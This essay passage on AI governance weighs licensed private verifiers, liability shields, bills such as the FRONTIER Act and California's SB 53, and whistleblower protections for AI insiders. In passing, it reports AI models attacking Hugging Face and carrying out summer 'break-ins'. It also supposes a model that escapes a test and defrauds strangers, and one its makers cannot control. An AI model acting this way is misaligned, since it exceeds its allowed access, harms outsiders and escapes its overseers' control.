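A strict verifier with the same number of clients would have a 99.95 per cent chance of a clean record. The lax verifier's clients are a hundred times more dangerous, but officials who looked only at results would almost certainly see no difference.

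Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge verifiers by more common events, such as a model injuring someone or damaging property. Near misses like the attack on Hugging Face would add to the evidence. This would help if small accidents and catastrophes have similar causes, an assumption that Weil's plan for punitive damages also relies on. If they don't, officials have to judge the verifiers' methods.

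### Will fear of losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Weil objects that developers would normally choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors and banks chose their rating agencies. In his view, competition between verifiers would therefore lower standards.

Ball's main safeguard against lax verifiers is that if the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that verifier certified loses its shield. Suppose companies A and B both use the most lenient verifier, and B's poorly checked model does serious damage. The commission revokes the verifier's licence, and A loses its shield along with B. That risk gives A a reason to avoid the verifier from the start.

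However, A may not be able to see how the verifier treats B. The penalty also becomes harder to use as the verifier grows. An official who closed the verifier of the three largest developers would expose all of them to lawsuits because of one company's failure. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four big accounting firms. In 2005, they let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Ball calls his safeguard a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

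He also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still lose a client if it were too strict.

Weil's deeper objection is that the state would need the expertise it supposedly lacks. To revoke a licence when it should be revoked, officials have to second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could do that reliably, he argues, it would have much less reason to outsource the work.

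This is only partly right, because checking a sample takes fewer people than checking everything. A government with 20 good AI experts might be able to check several verifiers but not every developer. Still, those 20 would need the same skills as the people they were checking.

The objection is more damaging to the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Before granting a licence, a Commerce Department official would have to find that "every element" of the verifier's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines the risk from a model as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. An official who can work that out could nearly regulate the developers directly. Ball's commission would only have to judge whether an applicant was technically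 able to do what it proposed.

The FRONTIER Act would help catch lax verifiers by letting the official order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. These assessments would be much like the back-checks in Gujarat if he chose the cases at random and sent a different verifier, but the bill requires neither.

The bill would protect verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. Few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, but under this rule a merely negligent verifier would risk only its licence and its reputation. Legislators could instead make each verifier deposit a large sum that it would forfeit for serious negligence, which would limit its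 losses without removing them.

### Nominated advisers and Boeing

Ball has pointed to London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM) as a working example of competing private overseers. The London Stock Exchange opened it in 1995 for smaller companies. Each company has to hire a nominated adviser, usually a bank or broker, which decides whether the company is fit to join and then advises it on following the rules. The exchange approves the advisers and can fine them or revoke their approval. An adviser can badly hurt a dishonest client by resigning, because the exchange then suspends trading in the company's shares and expels the company if it doesn't find a new adviser within a month.

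The results are mixed. *Post-listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that companies on AIM earned worse returns and failed more often than comparable companies on conventionally regulated exchanges. AIM is meant for risky companies, so differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of the gap. *IPO Survival in a Reputational Market* (Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed, 2012) found that companies with reputable advisers survived about two years longer than others. This suggests that an adviser's reputation has some effect, though good advisers may simply pick good companies.

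Investors on AIM can look up a company's adviser and refuse to buy the shares if they distrust that adviser, but a hospital that fears an attack by a rogue model can't protect itself that way.

Boeing is a more worrying precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to their manufacturers. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

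For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

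Delegation to a company's own staff goes further than anything Ball or Hadfield proposes. American airlines were extremely safe during most of the years in which the FAA delegated this work, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. But the FAA was an experienced agency with good engineers, and it still missed a fatal change because it depended on Boeing to report it. An AI licensing office would be new, and developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its planes. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act as a delegate and made it illegal to interfere with delegates' work.

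### What a liability shield does to care

Ball argues that developers need protection from lawsuits over misuse because AI will become a platform for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster telephones thousands of people, his victims can't sue the phone company. Ball compares a developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence. That person would soon go out of business if he had to pay for everything the apes did. Ball has also argued that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from publishing dangers they discover, since they may later want to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen them.

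The comparison with the phone company is weaker than it looks. A phone company doesn't normally listen to calls or help the fraudster write his script, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and watch for people trying to get around the refusals. Ball himself lists both among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. He also admits that many of the platform industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

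Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. The $5 billion example illustrates this. The company in it can spend $2 million to halve its $10 million of expected yearly harm. Here we assume that the accident would result from a user's misuse, and we ignore the verifier's fees.

| Expected yearly cost to the company | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Harm left for victims to bear |
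|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no shield | $10 million | $7 million | None, if the company can pay |
| Shield, and the certificate requires the precaution | $10 million, because it loses the shield | $2 million | $5 million |
| Shield, but the certificate does not require it | Nothing | $2 million | $10 million |

The liability shield prevents accidents as well as strict liability does if the verifier knows about a precaution and requires it. But a company has no financial reason to take a precaution the verifier has missed, or to look for others.

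The victims also lose their compensation. In the 1980s, when Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits, it created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Ball cites an estimate that 85 per cent of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with about half of what defendants pay in tort cases. The outline of his AI framework has no such fund.

Getting developers to join is also difficult. Under strict liability, the company in the example would accept a certificate that required the precaution, because it would save $5 million a year. But suppose the company expects to pay only 10 cents for each dollar of harm. If it skips the precaution, it expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on earning a shield. A verifier could attract it only with a certificate that demanded less. Developers therefore have the most reason to seek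 a shield where liability is strong, and removing liability does the most harm in those same cases.

Ball's shield would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. His example, given more than a year before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, was an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. But people would argue over what counts as "misuse". OpenAI says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, while his parents blame its design.

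He also suggests that legislators could end the shield, or weaken it to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, if an incident caused more than about $500 million in damage. This would largely answer Weil's objection in the $5 billion example, because the company would again face a lawsuit it could lose. It would work less well for a developer too poor to pay such a judgment.

### The bills and laws

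California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was close to Ball's idea. It would have given developers a shield from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Weil reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session and that Virginia has told a state commission to study licensed verifiers.

Connecticut enacted a much milder version in spring 2026 as part of SB 5, a broad law on AI and online safety. According to the state legislature's research office (OLR, 2026), the law's pilot programme lets the consumer-protection commissioner approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant has to name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each and propose a way to measure it. Applicants therefore make the first attempt at a judgement that the FRONTIER Act assigns to federal officials, though the commissioner still decides whom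 to approve.

A developer sued by a private person over an injury or property damage could show the court its certificate, but only if the verifier had checked for that kind of harm. The court would not have to accept the certificate as proof of reasonable care. The developer couldn't use it if the developer had been reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also couldn't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. The pilot will run from July 2027 to June 2030, so it has produced no evidence yet.

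The main proposal in Congress has changed considerably. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year and barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

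The sponsors then split the parts on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier's work would cover models that the developer used only internally, whereas Transluce can't report publicly on such models at OpenAI. The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a version with limited redactions within 30 days. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

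Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans, but their auditor wouldn't need a licence. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't shield developers from liability. A victim could still sue under ordinary tort law, though the developer would no doubt show the jury any favourable report. Fathom (2026) nevertheless welcomed the bill as "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification. Because the bill forces developers to take part, it doesn't need to offer them an incentive, so it avoids relying on the most doubtful of the four claims. This brings it closer to Hadfield and Clark's original scheme but increases government coercion.

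The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary and so arguably imposes no duty on anyone.

| Scheme | Who must take part? | Who licenses the verifiers? | What legal protection follows? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Nobody | A government commission | No tort suits over misuse by others, with exceptions | A proposal |
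| California SB 813 | Nobody | The attorney general | A shield from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Nobody | The consumer-protection commissioner | The developer may use the certificate as evidence in some private suits | Law; the pilot starts in July 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | The largest developers | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act's licensing plan | Replaced | A draft that its sponsors have replaced |
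| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | A Commerce Department official | None for developers; near-immunity for verifiers | Not law |

The developer would normally choose and pay the verifier in all of these schemes. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and a congressional watchdog to report each year on their independence, but it would not limit how often a developer may change verifiers. The Commerce Department could add such a limit in its detailed rules.

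Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will then have to reintroduce it in a House under Democratic control.

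### Who could accept licensed verifiers?

These schemes should appeal to people whose main complaint is that agencies are slow. A verifier can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, and under the FRONTIER Act it could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. The Commerce Department would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and after that the verifiers would do most of the technical updating.

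For people who doubt officials' expertise, the case for licensing verifiers depends on how little they think officials know. If they believe a government can hire a few dozen good experts but not several hundred, licensing is a sensible way to use those experts. People who doubt that officials could even tell a good verifier from a bad one should prefer Weil's compulsory insurance.

People who fear capture have good reason to reject most current designs. Having the state assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund would remove much of the problem, as it did in Gujarat. Even without that change, a captured verifier does less harm if victims can still sue the developer. People who fear capture should therefore prefer the FRONTIER Act to SB 813, although the federal bill gives the government more power.

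The opposite is true for someone who fears that officials will abuse their power. Connecticut's pilot gives officials little leverage, since if a verifier loses its approval, the developer loses only a piece of evidence. The FRONTIER Act gives them a great deal. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model with or without a verifier's report.

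A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer generally couldn't challenge it in court until a final order replaced it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. This exception may not help a developer who claims only that a particular order punished it for its public criticism, as Anthropic said of the Pentagon's measures.

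The bill includes some protection against abuse. Officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, which requires written reasons and notice to Congress. But Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk without claiming that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe, and the bill would leave that power unchanged.

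## Whistleblowers and the networks that support them

A licensed verifier, like any auditor, mostly sees what a developer shows it, but an employee may know about a test that nobody mentioned to the verifier.

The effect of a whistleblower's report depends on whom she tells. A company's board can stop a project, an auditor can compare her claim with the company's records, a journalist can publish it, and an agency can investigate. A court can order the company to produce documents, but only once somebody sues. Whom she tells also affects her legal protection. American statutes usually protect people who go to a manager or an official, but seldom those who go to the press.

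A leak is any disclosure of confidential information without permission. Some leakers are whistleblowers, but others only want to tell a reporter about an upcoming product. Incident reporting, by contrast, is a company's duty rather than an employee's choice. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal task force ordered work on incident reporting in October. Such systems collect only the incidents that companies notice and admit, but a whistleblower can report one that her company left out.

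### An insider's choice

The public gets most of the benefit from a warning, while the person who gives it bears most of the cost. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, says in *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* that legal fees are commonly between $20,000 and $200,000 if the employer retaliates. It also puts whistleblowers' lost income at 7 to 10 per cent a year on average.

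Employees of frontier developers can lose much more, because they receive a large part of their pay in shares. While a company is private, they can usually sell those shares only when it arranges a sale. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this gives the company enormous leverage. (Koch founded AIWI.)

Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds $2 million of shares. If speaking up would cost her a tenth of her income for five years and give her a 1 in 4 chance of losing the shares, her expected loss is $750,000 before legal fees. Some American programmes pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result. SB 53 offers no such reward. Its largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, so even a 30 per cent share would give her at most $300,000, less than half her expected loss.

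More people come forward when retaliation would hurt them less. The economists Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that American workers filed more workplace-safety complaints with the federal government when their states made dismissal less frightening by raising unemployment benefits.

### Who uncovers fraud

The best-known evidence on what insiders contribute comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) identified who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent, and auditors and the media 14 per cent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities fraud, revealed only 6 per cent.

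The SEC found few of the frauds, which gives sceptics of regulators some support, but other regulators found nearly as many as employees did. The figures also leave out undiscovered frauds, which the same three economists later estimated make up about two-thirds of all frauds.

In the version of the study published in 2010, 82 per cent of the named employees who came forward were later dismissed, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010) quotes the economists' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", except those who can bring a particular kind of lawsuit.

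That lawsuit comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to catch suppliers cheating the Union army. A private person who knows of a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The case stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If the department does and wins, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money. If she has to carry on alone, she can receive up to 30 per cent. Between 1987 and 2023, whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70 per cent, of the civil fraud money the government recovered, according to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

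Health care is a good place to look for the effect of these rewards because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain some of that gap. They found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

The False Claims Act should appeal to people who distrust agencies, since an insider can pursue a case after officials have declined it, although the Justice Department can still ask a judge to dismiss it. Its use for AI safety is limited because it covers only fraud against the government. It might apply to a developer that lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract, but it would not apply to one that only endangered strangers.

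Rewards may also deter fraud. Since 2011 the SEC has rewarded people whose tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme covered nearly all listed companies at once, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. But some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws, because state pension funds owned their shares. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that, relative to these companies, accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at companies for which the rewards were new. The estimate depends on the two groups being alike in other respects, and the programme began soon after a financial crisis that may have affected them differently. Jaron Wilde also found evidence of deterrence, in that companies were less likely to misreport their finances in the two years after an employee blew the whistle on them.

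All of this evidence concerns money. An accountant can show that a company booked a sale that never happened, and a court can work out the loss. An engineer who thinks a model might deceive its makers has no comparable document to offer as proof.

### What pilots report

Aviation has a system for reporting dangers before anybody is hurt. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

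The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their errors, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA's analysts remove the names and send warnings to the rest of the industry. The FAA promises not to fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, with exceptions such as crimes and accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

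Nobody has measured how many lives the system has saved, and flying became much safer for many reasons. Voluntary reports also can't show how common an error is, because most people who make it may not report it. But the volume of reports is good evidence that people will admit their mistakes to someone who can't punish them.

An AI company or a charity could run a similar reporting system without the government, but the protection from penalties would be hard to copy. Pilots report partly because of that protection, which requires an agency with penalties to waive. AI engineers have more to fear from their employers than from regulators, so a private system would need employers to promise leniency.

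### OpenAI's exit terms

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign so that he could speak freely, risking nearly $2 million of shares. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms, and he kept the shares. AIWI credits him and his colleagues with getting Anthropic to cancel a similar agreement too.

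In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to set up anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared came from legal activity.

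Publicity changed OpenAI's terms before any court or agency acted, but the document containing them was short, easy to understand and hard to defend. A dispute over whether a model's safety tests are good enough is much less likely to embarrass a company into changing its practices.

Some confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting problems even if no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC therefore bans companies from imposing agreements that discourage people from reporting to it, even if no one ever tries to enforce them. One company paid $18 million for breaking this rule. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

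### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 added reports of "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can make such reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this group could be a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and that courts may have to decide. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, although developers use them for a lot of safety testing.

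The danger also has to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but New York's ordinary whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argues that the law would not have protected any OpenAI employee who warned outsiders about the signs in Adam Raine's conversations. SB 53 wouldn't have protected that employee either, because only one life was at stake.

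SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief the board every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company then has to show that it would have treated her the same way even if she had not made a report. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large developer. Qualifying for protection is hard partly because of bargaining with the industry in the last weeks before the bill passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

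Connecticut's SB 5, which set up the pilot for licensed verifiers, also includes whistleblower protections. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure website for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered such reports since August 2026. The directive can protect contractors and whistleblowers' relatives. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect someone who goes public because she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. She must still be reporting a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so gross neglect of those risks would often be a breach.

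The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that whistleblowers who face retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury after 180 days. They would have to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation, and could win their jobs back with double back pay.

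The outcome of a whistleblower retaliation case can depend on how much the company has to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) supports the bill but finds several gaps. The bill's protection applies to dangers that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill doesn't clearly cover the loss of unvested shares or threats to an employee's visa. It leaves out most outside evaluators, such as a METR researcher who works on a developer's models but isn't on its payroll.

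The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. If Congress passes neither the bill nor the amendment by 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

### Help that needs no agency

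Several non-profits now help AI insiders without waiting for better laws. An employee who isn't sure whether she has seen something dangerous can use AIWI's "Third Opinion" service. She sends an anonymous question that reveals nothing confidential. AIWI finds independent experts, passes on the question and returns their answers through an encrypted tool. If she is still worried, AIWI introduces her to lawyers.

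Three groups offer whistleblowers legal advice and money. LASST, which specialises in AI safety cases, pays only legal costs. Psst and The Signals Network can also help with living expenses, personal security and mental health care. All three offer insiders free, confidential advice before they disclose anything, when a lawyer can still prevent a serious mistake.

Psst also tries to make insiders less conspicuous by bringing them together. An employee deposits her information in a digital safe. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a design that checks that she is an insider, encrypts her report and unlocks it only when enough people from the same company have reported the same problem. In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions.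 Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that Microsoft couldn't immediately identify the source and "go after one individual".

The safe works best for problems that many people know about. Suppose each employee who knows about a problem has a 10 per cent chance of making a deposit, and the safe opens when there are two deposits. The first depositor will almost certainly find a match if 59 colleagues also know, but has only a 41 per cent chance if five do. The most dangerous AI projects may also be the most secret, so a report about one could sit in the safe unread. In that case, it would be better for Psst's lawyers to represent the person alone, which they can also do.

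These groups can give an insider money, advice and moral support, but they can't get her job back, see the developer's records or stop a project. If the developer sues her, a judge will decide whether she broke her contract. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, concludes that official programmes work better when they offer rewards, protection, anonymity and advice, and have enough staff. Private groups already provide much of this, apart from the rewards and legal protection. His evidence comes from people who spoke up, so we can learn little from it about what would have persuaded those who stayed silent.

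### What AI insiders have disclosed

Most of the recent disclosures have been anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. In the cases AIWI studied, most insiders had raised the problem inside the company first.

Disclosures of specific documents have had the clearest effects. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and a senator opened an inquiry the day after publication.

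General warnings have reached many more people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. In October Coxon testified to the New York City Council.

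David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit that month. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). In November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most powerful models are safe to release (summarised in Raw Story, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models*, 2026).

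The effect of these warnings is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators better access in September, but they were already under pressure over their models' break-ins that summer, and Sanders had long wanted to regulate AI. Meta could fix its problem by deleting a few passages. Coxon's main complaint, however, was about the companies' priorities, and Anthropic could resolve it only by changing its strategy, perhaps only if its rivals changed theirs.

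### A lawful but dangerous training run

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that a current training run will produce a model its developer can't control. The company has broken no law that she knows of. Her manager has listened carefully and disagrees.

| Whom could she tell? | What could they do? | Would SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers, or the company's anonymous channel | Stop the run | Yes, if her job covers such risks and she has reasonable cause |
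| California's attorney general | Sue, if the company has broken the law | Yes, on the same conditions |
| An embedded assessor | Investigate, and perhaps publish | Not clearly |
| A journalist | Publish | No |
| A support group's lawyer | Advise her in confidence | No, but their conversation is normally privileged |

SB 53 covers loss of control of a model, which is the type of danger she is concerned about. She would still have to prove a "substantial and specific danger", which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out is hard because experts disagree widely about such risks. She may think the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, for example, while her manager thinks it is close to zero. The paper mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover her, but it might also cover an employee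 who gave the company's secrets to a rival he considered more responsible.

Even if the law protects her, there may be nobody outside the company who can act. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. The board could stop the run, but its quarterly briefing might come after the run has finished. The federal bill would protect her better but wouldn't let any official stop the run, and the company could argue that it responded appropriately because her manager listened to her carefully.

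Her best option may be to check whether the company has broken a promise in its safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. If the framework promised a test before a run like this one and the company skipped it, the run is not entirely lawful. Any employee can report that violation with legal protection, and the attorney general can seek a fine. A lawyer from one of the support groups could help her check the framework in an afternoon. This works only if the company promised something definite, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework vague.

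An employee who finds no violation can accept her manager's decision or go public without protection. Talking to an embedded assessor is a middle option, but Apollo would have to involve OpenAI unless OpenAI had already approved her as a contact.

### False alarms and secrets

Some insiders will raise false alarms in good faith. If 2,000 employees of frontier developers were in a position to notice a serious danger, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of raising a false alarm, there would be about 20 false alarms a year. Real emergencies are presumably much rarer, so most alarms would be false even if every employee were honest and competent. Somebody has to sort the real alarms from the false ones, and there can be many reports to sort. The SEC, for example, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

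A false alarm does little harm if a discreet expert hears it first, but a great deal if it reaches 100 million people overnight. This is a good reason to have services like Third Opinion and internal channels that employees trust, but it does little to justify making public warnings illegal, because insiders often go public after their company has ignored them.

Developers also have good reasons to keep secrets. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a man accused of spying at OpenAI, as Hashim and Irwin report. A description of a dangerous training method could also help somebody repeat it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that are legal. An insider can often avoid the problem by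 describing the danger and leaving out the method. The public can understand that a company skipped a safety test without knowing how it trains its model.

Whistleblowing is harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An accountant who reports a fraud can look for work at thousands of other companies, but a specialist in training very large models has only a few possible employers, all of which may prefer discreet staff. The specialist's team may also be so small that even an anonymous report identifies its source. Still, speaking up doesn't always end a career in AI. William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter and testified to the Senate about OpenAI, now works at Anthropic.

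Employees gain some protection when a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report securities fraud. If Anthropic misled investors about a serious safety problem, an employee who knew the truth could report it to the SEC and might earn a reward. She will also be able to sell her shares once any initial restrictions end, without waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

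## What only a state can do

An engineer who warns about a lawful but dangerous training run may find that nobody outside her company has the power to stop it. Supporters of regulation think private mechanisms leave several gaps of this kind. Their argument amounts to a test, under which private mechanisms can control a harm only if four conditions hold:

- Victims can find somebody answerable, meaning a person or firm that could have prevented the harm and that the law holds responsible.
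- That person or firm, together with any insurer, can pay for the loss.
- Outsiders can learn of the danger.
- The firm has consented to the mechanism, or a court can reach it.

Lawsuits need a defendant who can pay, much as Shavell argued. Insurers, auditors and customers can't act on a danger they don't know about. Standards bodies and audits depend most on the developer's consent, since a developer can usually leave the body or cancel the audit.

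### Five harms

| Harm | Is somebody answerable? | Can they pay? | Can outsiders learn of the danger? | Consent, or a court's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms its user | Yes, the developer | Usually | Yes, from the chat logs | Yes |
| An agent damages a stranger's business | Yes, if the victim can trace it | Usually | Often only if the developer admits it | Usually |
| Criminals misuse a downloaded model | The criminal, and perhaps the developer | The criminal seldom can | Yes, but often too late | Often not |
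| A foreign state steals a model | The thief, and perhaps the developer | The thief won't | Only if somebody detects the theft | Not the thief |
| Somebody starts a pandemic with AI help | Perhaps nobody | No | Not safely in full | Perhaps not |

The first harm passes the test. Adam Raine's parents may lose their case, but they knew which company to sue, and they could sue it in California because it has an office in San Francisco. OpenAI also has money to pay damages and transcripts that can serve as evidence.

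When an agent damages a stranger's business, the main difficulty is tracing the agent, as Hugging Face found. Developers could agree on a standard that made every agent identify itself to the computers it contacts. This would help with accidents caused by honest companies' agents, but a criminal would leave the identifier off. A law could make developers keep records of what their agents do and notify anyone those agents harm. Lawsuits could then handle most cases, if legislators also let victims recover purely financial losses.

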